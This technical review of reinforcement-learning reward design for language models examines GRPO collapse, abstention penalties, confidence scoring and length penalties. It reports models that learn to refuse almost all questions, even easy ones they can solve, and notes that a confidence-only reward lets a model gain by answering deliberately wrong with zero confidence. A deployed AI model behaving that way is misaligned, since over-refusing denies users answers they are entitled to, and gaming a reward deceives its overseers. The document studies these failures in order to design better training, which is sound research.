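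By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalised those good searches because the final answer was wrong. The model began to write random, nonsensical tokens before training failed completely. Its response length and share of valid searches stayed nearly constant until then, so it had not learned to give up. This happened without a separate penalty, because GRPO gives a wrong answer with a reward of 0 a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group is right.

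The researchers prevented the breakdown by adding a term that acts only when a response becomes less likely, and only on the tokens responsible. This result supports their explanation, although a term that restrains updates might also stabilise training for other reasons.

### Training on wrong answers alone

If negative updates were enough to cause collapse, a model trained only on them should fail quickly. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses per problem, discarded the correct ones and gave each wrong one a score of −1.

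The larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 63.2% to 75.7% on a standard test set, close to the 76.3% it reached with GRPO. It also kept the variety of its answers, solving 96.9% of the problems when given 256 tries at each, the same as before training. It solved 95.5% after GRPO and 91.2% after training on correct answers alone. On a harder competition, its single-try success rate rose from 6.1% to 10.0%.

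Their explanation relies on the same redistribution of probability. When training makes a wrong step less likely, the lost probability moves to alternatives that were already fairly likely, and for a model this capable, many of those are right. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as those required by ordinary grammar, hardly change, because the update shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

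Several conditions differ from those in which a policy gives up:

- A refusal would presumably score −1 like any other wrong answer, so no fallback response was cheaper than a failed attempt. Only a correct answer avoided the penalty.
- The model already solved 63% of the test problems on one try and 88% within eight, so it had good alternatives. A policy that almost never succeeds has few.
- The researchers switched normalisation off. They had to, because identical scores of −1 would have produced advantages of zero. The size of the penalty therefore kept its meaning.

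Even then, performance declined after hundreds of updates. Adding the correct responses back at one tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline. This suggests that a policy needs some positive examples over a long run, though they can carry less weight than in standard training.

The result also depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Training only on wrong answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though training on both right and wrong answers helped more. It damaged the reasoning of a model already trained on a stronger model's outputs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to updates that kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant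 ones.

That seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, in which the most likely token gains probability. The two are compatible if that token is the next to be penalised. Each update then moves probability to the most likely remaining token, and over many updates the policy may run out of sensible ones. A fallback response that avoids the penalty would stop this process once the policy reached it.

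*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to predict a whole run from one update. The study measured, at points throughout training, whether the negative part of each update moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end. When the model trained only on examples to avoid, the negative part steadily moved it towards those responses. In ordinary GRPO and in PPO, the negative part mostly counteracted the positive part and didn't steer the model towards any stable target. So when a policy trained with GRPO settles on refusals, the positive advantages of those refusals probably contribute more than the probability displaced from failed attempts.

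### A collapse to four tokens

A model can appear to give up without any penalty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 software-repair tasks. The model issued commands in a sealed environment and earned a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 steps, its outputs shrank to about four tokens, too few to repair anything. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03.

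The reward contained no penalty, and the training used no KL anchor. A four-token output scored 0, the same as a failed long attempt, and a successful attempt scored 1, so the reward never favored the short output.

Verma offers two explanations. The first is that success was so rare that the model shifted to a short, safe response. This can't be the whole explanation, because a short response was no safer than any other failure. The second is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With this run's 20% limit, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops reinforcing it, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. Promising but unlikely choices therefore gain little, and the policy narrows to the choices it already favors.

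In the next run, Verma kept the same reward but added a weak KL anchor and Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on the tokens that reduce entropy fastest. Entropy stopped collapsing, which suggests that the update rule caused the collapse, rather than the balance of rewards. Because the run included both changes, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

Rare successes may have started the collapse. In Li and Shi's software-repair experiment, the version without penalties or extra rewards also solved almost nothing, but its behaviour stayed steady throughout training because groups of identical failures produce no update. Verma's model succeeded occasionally, and each success would have had a large advantage, which would also have reinforced any accidental features of that rollout. Once a policy gives nearly the same output every time, all its rollouts score alike and the updates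 stop, so it can't recover. Li and Shi saw this kind of deadlock in another of their tasks.

By the sixth version, Verma's training stayed stable for 146 steps, with extra rewards for activity such as running commands. But only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model had not improved at fixing bugs.

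## Penalties for wrong answers: models that stop answering

A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer should teach a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above the break-even rate, λ/(1+λ). But some models trained this way stopped answering almost entirely, even on questions they could still solve. Others learned to abstain mainly on questions they would have got wrong.

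### The case against rewarding guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. When the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

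Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They therefore propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers, instead of adding more tests for false statements. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold τ. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose τ/(1−τ) points, so answering would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded τ. At a threshold of 90%, for example, the penalty would be 9 points. Because the threshold is in the prompt, the same model could adjust how cautiously it answers.

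This proposal concerns tests. Unlike a test score, a training score changes how the model responds next time, so a penalty that works well in a test may have side effects in training.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses how training with the three-way reward can end in near-total abstention. In its mathematical model, this collapse requires three conditions:

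- **Answering everything loses points on average.** The average success rate on the training questions is below the break-even rate.
- **The questions share a bounded readout.** The policy decides whether to answer from a confidence signal with a limited range, and the same few weights turn that signal into a decision for every question. An update on one question therefore affects the others.
- **Abstaining is a single action.** The policy either answers or refuses, and a refusal always earns the same score.

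Suppose the penalty λ is 4.5, so answering breaks even at 82% accuracy. Of the training questions, 80% are hard, and the policy's answers to them are right 25% of the time. The other 20% are easy, and its answers to them are right 95% of the time. An answer averages −3.1 points on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one, so the best policy would answer only the easy questions. But the hard questions are more common, and their average loss is larger than the average gain on easy ones. They therefore dominate the updates to the shared weights, and the policy becomes less likely to answer the easy questions too.

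If the policy had a separate setting for each question, the easy and hard questions could not interfere with each other. The researchers prove that, if the KL anchor is weak, each setting would then move towards the right decision, except on questions very close to break-even.

Models often lose more points than they gain on hard factual questions. When the benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, with λ set to 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

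#### Why the KL anchor does not stop it

A KL anchor to a reference model that answers most questions should counteract this. To see why it fails, let the policy answer with probability $a=1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a score that training adjusts. If an answer earns $m$ points on average, the reward and the anchor push on $v$ as follows:

$$\text{reward: }\;a(1-a)\,m\qquad\qquad\text{anchor: }\;\beta\,a(1-a)\,(v_0-v)$$

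Here $v_0$ is the reference model's value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. The factor $a(1-a)$ appears in both the reward term and the anchor term and approaches zero as the policy stops answering, so the anchor weakens at the same rate as the reward.

For example, suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time, so $v_0=2$, and β is 0.001. Once the policy answers only 0.1% of the time, $v$ is about −6.9. On the hard questions above, the reward then pushes $v$ down with a strength of 3.1, and the anchor pushes it up with a strength of 0.009. These are the strengths before multiplying by the shared factor, which makes both a thousand times smaller.

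The total penalty for refusing everything is also small, at β times ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per question, while refusing everything avoids a loss of about 2 points per question. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would make the penalty for never answering infinite, so the model would still answer sometimes, but the usual anchor doesn't use that order.

#### A reward curve that looks healthy

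The collapse also has a characteristic speed. Take a single type of question with a negative $m$, and ignore the anchor. Once $a$ is small, $v$ falls at a rate of about $a|m|$, and $a$ shrinks in proportion to both itself and that rate:

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx-|m|a^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\approx\frac{1}{|m|t}$$

The mean reward is $-a|m|$, or about $-1/t$, where $t$ is training time, so doubling the training time halves the remaining loss. The researchers prove that a mixture of questions follows the same law, up to logarithmic factors, while the proof's conditions hold.

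On a graph, this looks like ordinary learning with diminishing returns, but the ideal policy in the example would earn about 0.15 points per question by still answering the easy ones.

A policy that has mostly stopped answering can recover. It slowly gets better at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, and once its few remaining answers are mostly to easy questions, training favors answering again. In the model, this can take far longer than a realistic training run.

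### Group normalisation replaces the chosen penalty

GRPO changes the speed of the collapse and the effective penalty. While several rollouts in a group still answer, the standard deviation of the scores shrinks roughly as the square root of $a$. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the gradient against answering shrinks more slowly than it would without the division, and the remaining loss falls roughly as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$.

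When answers become so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, λ stops affecting training. Like the lone refusal in the previous section, a lone answer gets an advantage of fixed size, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong. Training then encourages the model to answer questions it gets right more than 50% of the time, as if λ were 1. With λ at 4.5, the model should decline to answer a question it solves 60% of the time, because answering averages −1.2 points. But group normalisation keeps the model from declining every time, and the answer rate settles at roughly one answer per group.

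The researchers tested these predictions by training a decision rule with four adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model. The push against answering varied as $a^{0.507}$ with normalisation, close to the predicted square root, and as $a^{0.951}$ with only the group average subtracted, where the prediction was $a^1$. When answers were rare, changing λ from 1 to 9 made no measurable difference.

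DAPO's filter, which discards groups with identical scores, doesn't solve the problem. It makes each update stronger, but finding enough groups with mixed scores takes proportionally more rollouts, so the average effect on the model per rollout stays the same.

#### Stated thresholds in training

Experiments with stated confidence thresholds provide separate evidence that normalisation removes the effect of the penalty's size. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier method that put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The threshold had no effect on how models trained this way behaved. The researchers found that most groups contained only one or two distinct scores, so normalisation gave a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1.

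They stopped dividing by the standard deviation and trained a 4-billion-parameter model. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold.

Without the division, penalties for very high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying every score by 1−τ solves this. A right answer then earns 1−τ and a wrong one loses τ, so the break-even rate stays the same. But when He and colleagues scaled the scores this way from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds. They got better results by starting with the full penalties and gradually introducing the scaling.

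### Evidence from simulations and language models

The simulations in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* used two types of question, with success rates of 90% and 20%, and a wrong-answer penalty λ of 4.5. The policy received a noisy signal of which type it faced. The best policy would answer 47% of the questions with a strong signal, 26% with a medium one and 3.5% with a weak one. After training, the policy answered no questions in any of these cases when it always took the more likely of its two options, answering or abstaining. With λ at 1, answering every question earned a positive reward on average, and no collapse occurred.

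With a medium signal, the mean reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time, but on every question the policy remained more likely to refuse than to answer until somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000 units. With a weak signal, it still refused every question after 10 million units.

The researchers then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions. About 80% of the training questions were hard for the model, with success rates of 15% to 35%, and it solved the rest at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

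On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

A control run showed that the hard questions caused the collapse through the reward. The researchers kept these questions in training and left the KL anchor on, but removed the questions' effect through the reward. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repeats. The reward gradient was 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed models, where the anchor's gradient was below one billionth.

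In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It had started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could solve. After the collapse, it answered almost no questions for about 6,000 updates and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65 because it still refused many easy questions. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten updates and never dipped.

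These experiments show convincingly that hard questions can suppress answers to easy ones, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose a mixture of questions that made answering lose points, and they made the model decide with its first token whether to answer, before it could reason about the question. Both models also came from the same family.

#### A race between learning and giving up

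*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested the three-way reward on school mathematics problems with another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering should earn more reward than abstaining only at penalties below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At a penalty of about 2.9, the model still kept answering in the only run. At about 9.4, it collapsed in both runs and answered at most 3% of held-out problems.

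The surviving run suggests that a model can start below break-even and improve quickly enough to rise above it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on a logic task with a different fallback. The model could make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward, or attempt a harder answer that was rewarded only if a checker accepted its evidence. The control runs instead rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The checker's rewards and the random rewards had the same average value at first, but only the checker's increased as the model improved.

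In nine matched pairs of models, attempts initially earned less reward than the fallback. All nine models given random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine trained with the checker avoided collapse and two more had an unclear outcome. Most of the five that avoided collapse started just below break-even. Improvement can therefore prevent collapse when the penalty is slightly excessive, but it is unlikely to make up for a very large one.

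### Why other models learned to abstain selectively

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used ordinary GRPO and a penalty of 1 to train models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that also received web pages with each question produced these results:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
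| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave slightly fewer right answers than one trained for accuracy alone, but half as many wrong ones. On a set of hard questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* gives two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse. First, normalisation would set the effective penalty to 1, and TruthRL's penalty was already 1. Second, the model could consult web pages, so answering every question probably earned a positive reward on average. The table supports the second reason, because the model that almost never abstained was right about 60% of the time, above the break-even rate of 50%.

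But Wei and colleagues also trained models without web pages. In that setting, the Llama model trained only for accuracy answered 42.8% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, so answering every question would have lost points on average under the three-way reward. The model trained with that reward still answered 55% of the questions, most of them correctly. An average loss from answering everything is therefore not enough to cause collapse in a real model.

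A likely reason is that the model in TruthRL reasoned step by step before writing either an answer or "I don't know", which could have helped it tell whether it knew the answer. The collapsed Qwen models had to choose before writing anything else. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

Large penalties can also teach models to abstain more often on hard questions than on easy ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with penalties of up to 10. The penalised models abstained on 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the model was right about 90% of the time when it answered, close to the 91% needed to break even.

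#### The grader and the score for abstaining

In TruthRL, training did collapse when Wei and colleagues replaced the grader. Their main runs used a language model to judge whether an answer was correct. With a simple rule-based check instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong. The rule-based check probably rejects many correct answers because of unexpected wording, so answering earns less reward than it should. Whether a given penalty causes collapse can therefore depend on the grader.

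They also varied the score for abstaining while keeping the other scores at +1 and −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats this score as a setting to tune.

| Score for abstaining | Break-even rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

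As expected, models abstained more often as the break-even rate rose, but the increase was gradual. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

### Training confidence instead of refusal

The repair proposed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* is to remove refusal from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the developer picks a threshold and hides any answer whose confidence falls below it. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

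$$R=\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, which means the model earns the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, the best reported confidence is $c=p$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, which doesn't fade as confidence approaches zero. If a model reports 10% confidence on a question it solves 90% of the time, training still pushes its confidence up strongly.

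#### Rewards for being certainly wrong

The term $\alpha Y$ is necessary because a confidence score alone creates a new fallback, which is to give a deliberately wrong answer and report zero confidence. The table compares this fallback with an honest attempt at a question the model solves 30% of the time. It omits the constant 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% confidence | Deliberate error, 0% confidence |
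|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier score | +0.09 | 0 |
| 2 × correctness + Brier score | +0.39 | 0 |

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its penalties are unbounded, and in this example they outweigh the reward for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites this danger as a reason to prefer the Brier score, whose penalty never exceeds 1.

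*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score with equal weights. Its models reported confidence much more accurately than models trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and their answers were about as accurate. With equal weights, however, an honest attempt averages $p^2$ points, so the incentive to improve almost disappears when $p$ is near zero. The proposed repair therefore gives correctness a weight above 1.

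The equal-weight reward is closely related to the stated thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose that an answer counts only if its confidence exceeds a threshold τ, and then earns 1−τ if right and loses τ if wrong. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{right: }\int_0^c(1-\tau)\,d\tau=c-\frac{c^2}{2},\qquad\text{wrong: }-\int_0^c\tau\,d\tau=-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

Doubling these gives exactly the sum of correctness and the Brier term. This reward trains the model for all thresholds at once, rather than for the one threshold set by a single penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of average and shows that some thresholds can count more than others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that honest reporting remains the best strategy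 as long as every threshold has some weight.

#### How well the repair works

In the simulations where training with the three-way reward ended with no questions being answered, the confidence method produced answers to 44% of questions with strong signals, 25% with medium signals and 3% with weak signals, close to the ideal shares. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of the easy questions cleared the threshold by the end.

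A proper scoring rule does not ensure better decisions if part of the reward is flat. When researchers gave every confidence level below 75% the same score, the simulated model's confidence settled at 74.99%, and its decisions did not improve and often got worse.

In the language-model tests, a small additional component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the researchers did not test whether the model could learn to state its confidence in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained models to write their confidence as a number, but He and colleagues found that a model they trained with that method used only multiples of 0.1, which limits how finely a developer can set the threshold.

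They also compared confidence reporting with their own method, which keeps refusal as an action and states the threshold in the prompt. They scored both methods at ten thresholds, adding points for right answers and subtracting points for wrong ones. Averaged over eight benchmarks, confidence reporting scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), while stated thresholds scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). Training can therefore keep refusal and still avoid a collapse. Stated thresholds may help because the same model is also trained with low thresholds, where answering raises the expected reward even on hard questions.

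## Penalties for length: answers that shrink until accuracy falls

A policy can avoid a penalty for wrong answers by refusing to answer. It can reduce a length penalty by reasoning less while still answering every question. It then falls back on brief guesses, so accuracy falls but refusals don't increase.

Developers use length penalties mainly to cut costs. A reasoning model's wrong answers tend to be its longest. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Training can also lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues trained a chat model with a learned reward model, and its average response on one test doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

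### The main formulas

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ the length of the response in tokens, and $L$ the maximum length. The simplest penalty charges for every token:

$$R=c-\lambda\frac{\ell}{L}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.037, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of success by at least 3.7 percentage points.

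A soft penalty applies only near the limit. It is zero until the last $B$ tokens, then grows steadily to its maximum $m$:

$$R=c-m\,\frac{\ell-(L-B)}{B}\qquad\text{for }L-B<\ell\le L$$

In DAPO, $m$ is 1. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning models, uses the same formula with a maximum penalty of 0.1, while a correct answer scores 1.0. With this formula, the score falls gradually before the program cuts the response off.

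A correct-only reward gives a bonus for brevity, but only to right answers:

$$R=c\left[1+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)\right]$$

The table compares these rewards on a hard problem that the policy solves 15% of the time with 6,000 tokens of reasoning and 2% of the time with a 200-token guess. Both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are 0.3, and the soft penalty starts above 6,000 tokens.

| Reward | Long attempt | Brief guess |
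|---|---|---|
| Cost per token | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Soft penalty near the limit | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | +0.16 | +0.03 |

Only the per-token penalty favors the guess. Under the correct-only reward, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, and the bonus adds at most 30% to the score of a right one. So a shorter response can average a higher score than a longer one only if it is right at least 77% as often.

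*SmartThinker* (2026) makes the related objection that fixed weights can suppress long but valid solutions to hard problems as if they were wrong. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), a fixed penalty per token shortened responses but reduced accuracy from about 82% to 74%. A penalty based on comparing each response with others in its group cut the length from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000, while accuracy stayed near 82%.

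### A test of very small penalties

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of which length rewards cause collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, changing only the reward. Apart from a separate point for the right format, most of their rewards fit one formula:

$$R=c+\alpha\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

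The weight $\alpha$ sets the bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the length term for wrong ones. Here, a run counts as collapsed if average reasoning length on MATH-500 falls below 500 tokens and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

They fixed $\alpha$ at 0.3 and varied $\beta$. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average length, counting both the reasoning and the final answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

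| $\beta$ | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a positive $\beta$ collapsed. Even with $\beta$ at 0.01, a thirtieth of the bonus for correct answers, the model had collapsed by step 800. Lee and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on whether the score of a wrong answer varies with its length, not on how much it varies.

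#### Whether the size really doesn't matter

Group normalisation could explain part of this result. All the runs used ordinary GRPO, so the size of $\beta$ can cancel when all 16 responses to a problem fail. But such groups are uncommon except on very hard problems, making up 2.8% of groups at a success rate of 20%. The size of $\beta$ still matters in groups with both right and wrong answers. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a 1,000-token difference between two wrong answers in such a group changes the advantage by only about 0.003.

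Lee and colleagues also argue that updates explode when failed responses have nearly equal lengths, because the standard deviation approaches zero. This doesn't follow, since the differences between scores shrink at the same rate. In the two-response case they analyse, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed 3.87. But normalisation does keep the pressure towards short answers at full strength even when the lengths differ by only a few tokens.

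The sweep is weak evidence about $\beta$. One of the two runs with $\beta=0$ also collapsed, and its lengths stayed close to those of the run at 0.01 throughout the decline, so the tiny penalty may have made no difference. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of $\beta$, all three runs with positive $\beta$ would collapse one time in eight.

As printed, the formula deducts the most from the shortest wrong answers. With $\beta$ at 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 points and one of 7,000 tokens loses 0.015. The proposed explanation assumes the opposite, a penalty that grows with length. The results fit the printed formula better. At step 600, the models trained with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 averaged 1,598, 1,823 and 2,912 tokens, so larger weights went with longer responses. Each value had only one run, so this could be chance, and the formula could also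 be a misprint.

The other rewards in the comparison don't settle the question. A penalty of $0.3\,\ell/L$ on every response, right or wrong, led to collapse, with accuracy falling from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0%. GRPO-LEAD also collapsed, although it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length and applies length pressure only to right ones. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count it among the methods that penalise the length of wrong answers. Their results show that making a length penalty tiny does not reliably prevent collapse, but not that every length penalty on wrong answers causes it. A better test would repeat the sweep several times, with and without the division by the standard deviation.

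### Why rewarding only correct answers was not enough

The balance of rewards alone does not easily explain why the run with $\beta=0$ collapsed. Applying its reward formula to the MATH-500 averages gives a score of about 0.97 before training, 1.05 at step 400 and 0.76 at the end. These estimates are rough because the training problems were different, but they suggest that training kept shortening the answers after shorter answers had begun to lower the reward.

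Lee and colleagues attribute this collapse to excessive compression of correct answers. Group normalisation may explain why this happens, because it also magnifies small differences between right answers. When all 16 responses are right, they differ only in their brevity bonus, and normalisation cancels the bonus's weight, just as it cancels the penalty's weight when all 16 fail. Such groups are common on easy problems. A policy that solves a problem 97% of the time gets all 16 right in 61% of groups.

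For example, suppose that eight responses in a group are long and always right, and the other eight are short and sometimes wrong. A short right answer earns an extra 0.01 points. Without the division, the short responses would have to be right 99% of the time to match the long ones' average score. With the division, training favors the short responses if they are right more than about 84% of the time, because each one gets an advantage of +1 whenever the whole group is right, even though the scores hardly differ. As the policy's answers get shorter, the same comparison applies to even shorter ones, so accuracy could fall much further with repeated cuts.

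Li and colleagues report a case that fits this account. They tested a penalty from earlier work that applies only to correct responses and depends on how many standard deviations a response's length is from its group's average. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.2% under ordinary GRPO, 76.0% with a maximum deduction of only 0.01 points, and 60.5% with a maximum of 0.2. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, both penalized versions still scored about 41%, the same as ordinary GRPO.

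Accuracy fell most on the easy problems because a confident model writes answers of nearly equal length, so even one extra token can count as a large deviation. For example, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2*i* by 90 degrees, the trained model wrote one line of incorrect working and answered −2*i* instead of −2 + 7*i*.

Collapse can also go unnoticed if the test is too easy. Lee and colleagues classify the other run with $\beta=0$ as stable because it still scored 84.4% on MATH-500. But its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, and from 30% to 10% (nine problems to three) on AIME 2025.

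#### A reward that adjusts during training

The proposed solution, ACOER, gives the bonus only to correct answers and measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus weight starts small, at 0.02, then rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
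|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.4% | −62% |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 78.1% | −56% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 36.7% | −33% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 55.3% | −46% |

The model cut its token use by 79% on the easiest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale and by 53% on the hardest fifth, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

These are good results, but they come from a single training run, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse on MATH-500. Under GRPO, the adjustable weight cancels in any group where every answer is right, so lowering it doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief there. The published formula also takes the logarithm of a negative number for correct answers more than 2% longer than the recent average, so the code presumably limits that value.

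### Answers that shrink without a length penalty

Some of the shortening in these experiments would have happened without an explicit length penalty. When Lee and colleagues trained the model for accuracy alone, its responses on MATH-500 still became 26% shorter. One likely reason is the limit of 8,192 tokens. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit for correctness and probably loses the point for format too, so the limit acts as a length penalty.

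*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many experiments on length control allow about 4,000 tokens per response, although the models were allowed 16,000 to 24,000 in earlier training. The paper warns that the tighter limit may itself teach models to write less, whatever the length reward. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control run with the same limit and no length reward.

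Reasoning can also collapse in length without a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model that answers questions about audio recordings learned under ordinary GRPO to write almost nothing before its answer. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps without a length penalty made the responses grow without limit. With both the reward and the penalty, the length stayed stable. A length penalty can therefore be useful when another part of the reward favors longer reasoning.

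Fatemi and colleagues saw a similar collapse on the four olympiad problems that their model never solved. Responses had grown longer under PPO with a constant negative reward, but they shrank to fewer than 80 tokens under GRPO, where every failure scored 0. All the advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty could affect the model, and the researchers suggest that shorter responses had a smaller penalty. That explanation seems incomplete, because the KL penalty is already at its minimum before training starts.

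### Discounting instead of charging per token

Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on each step can create a local optimum in which the model stops early, much as the car in Mountain Car learns to stand still. The penalty is also hard to set because problems differ widely in how many steps they need. It must be large enough to affect the model's choices, but its total must not outweigh the reward for a right answer.

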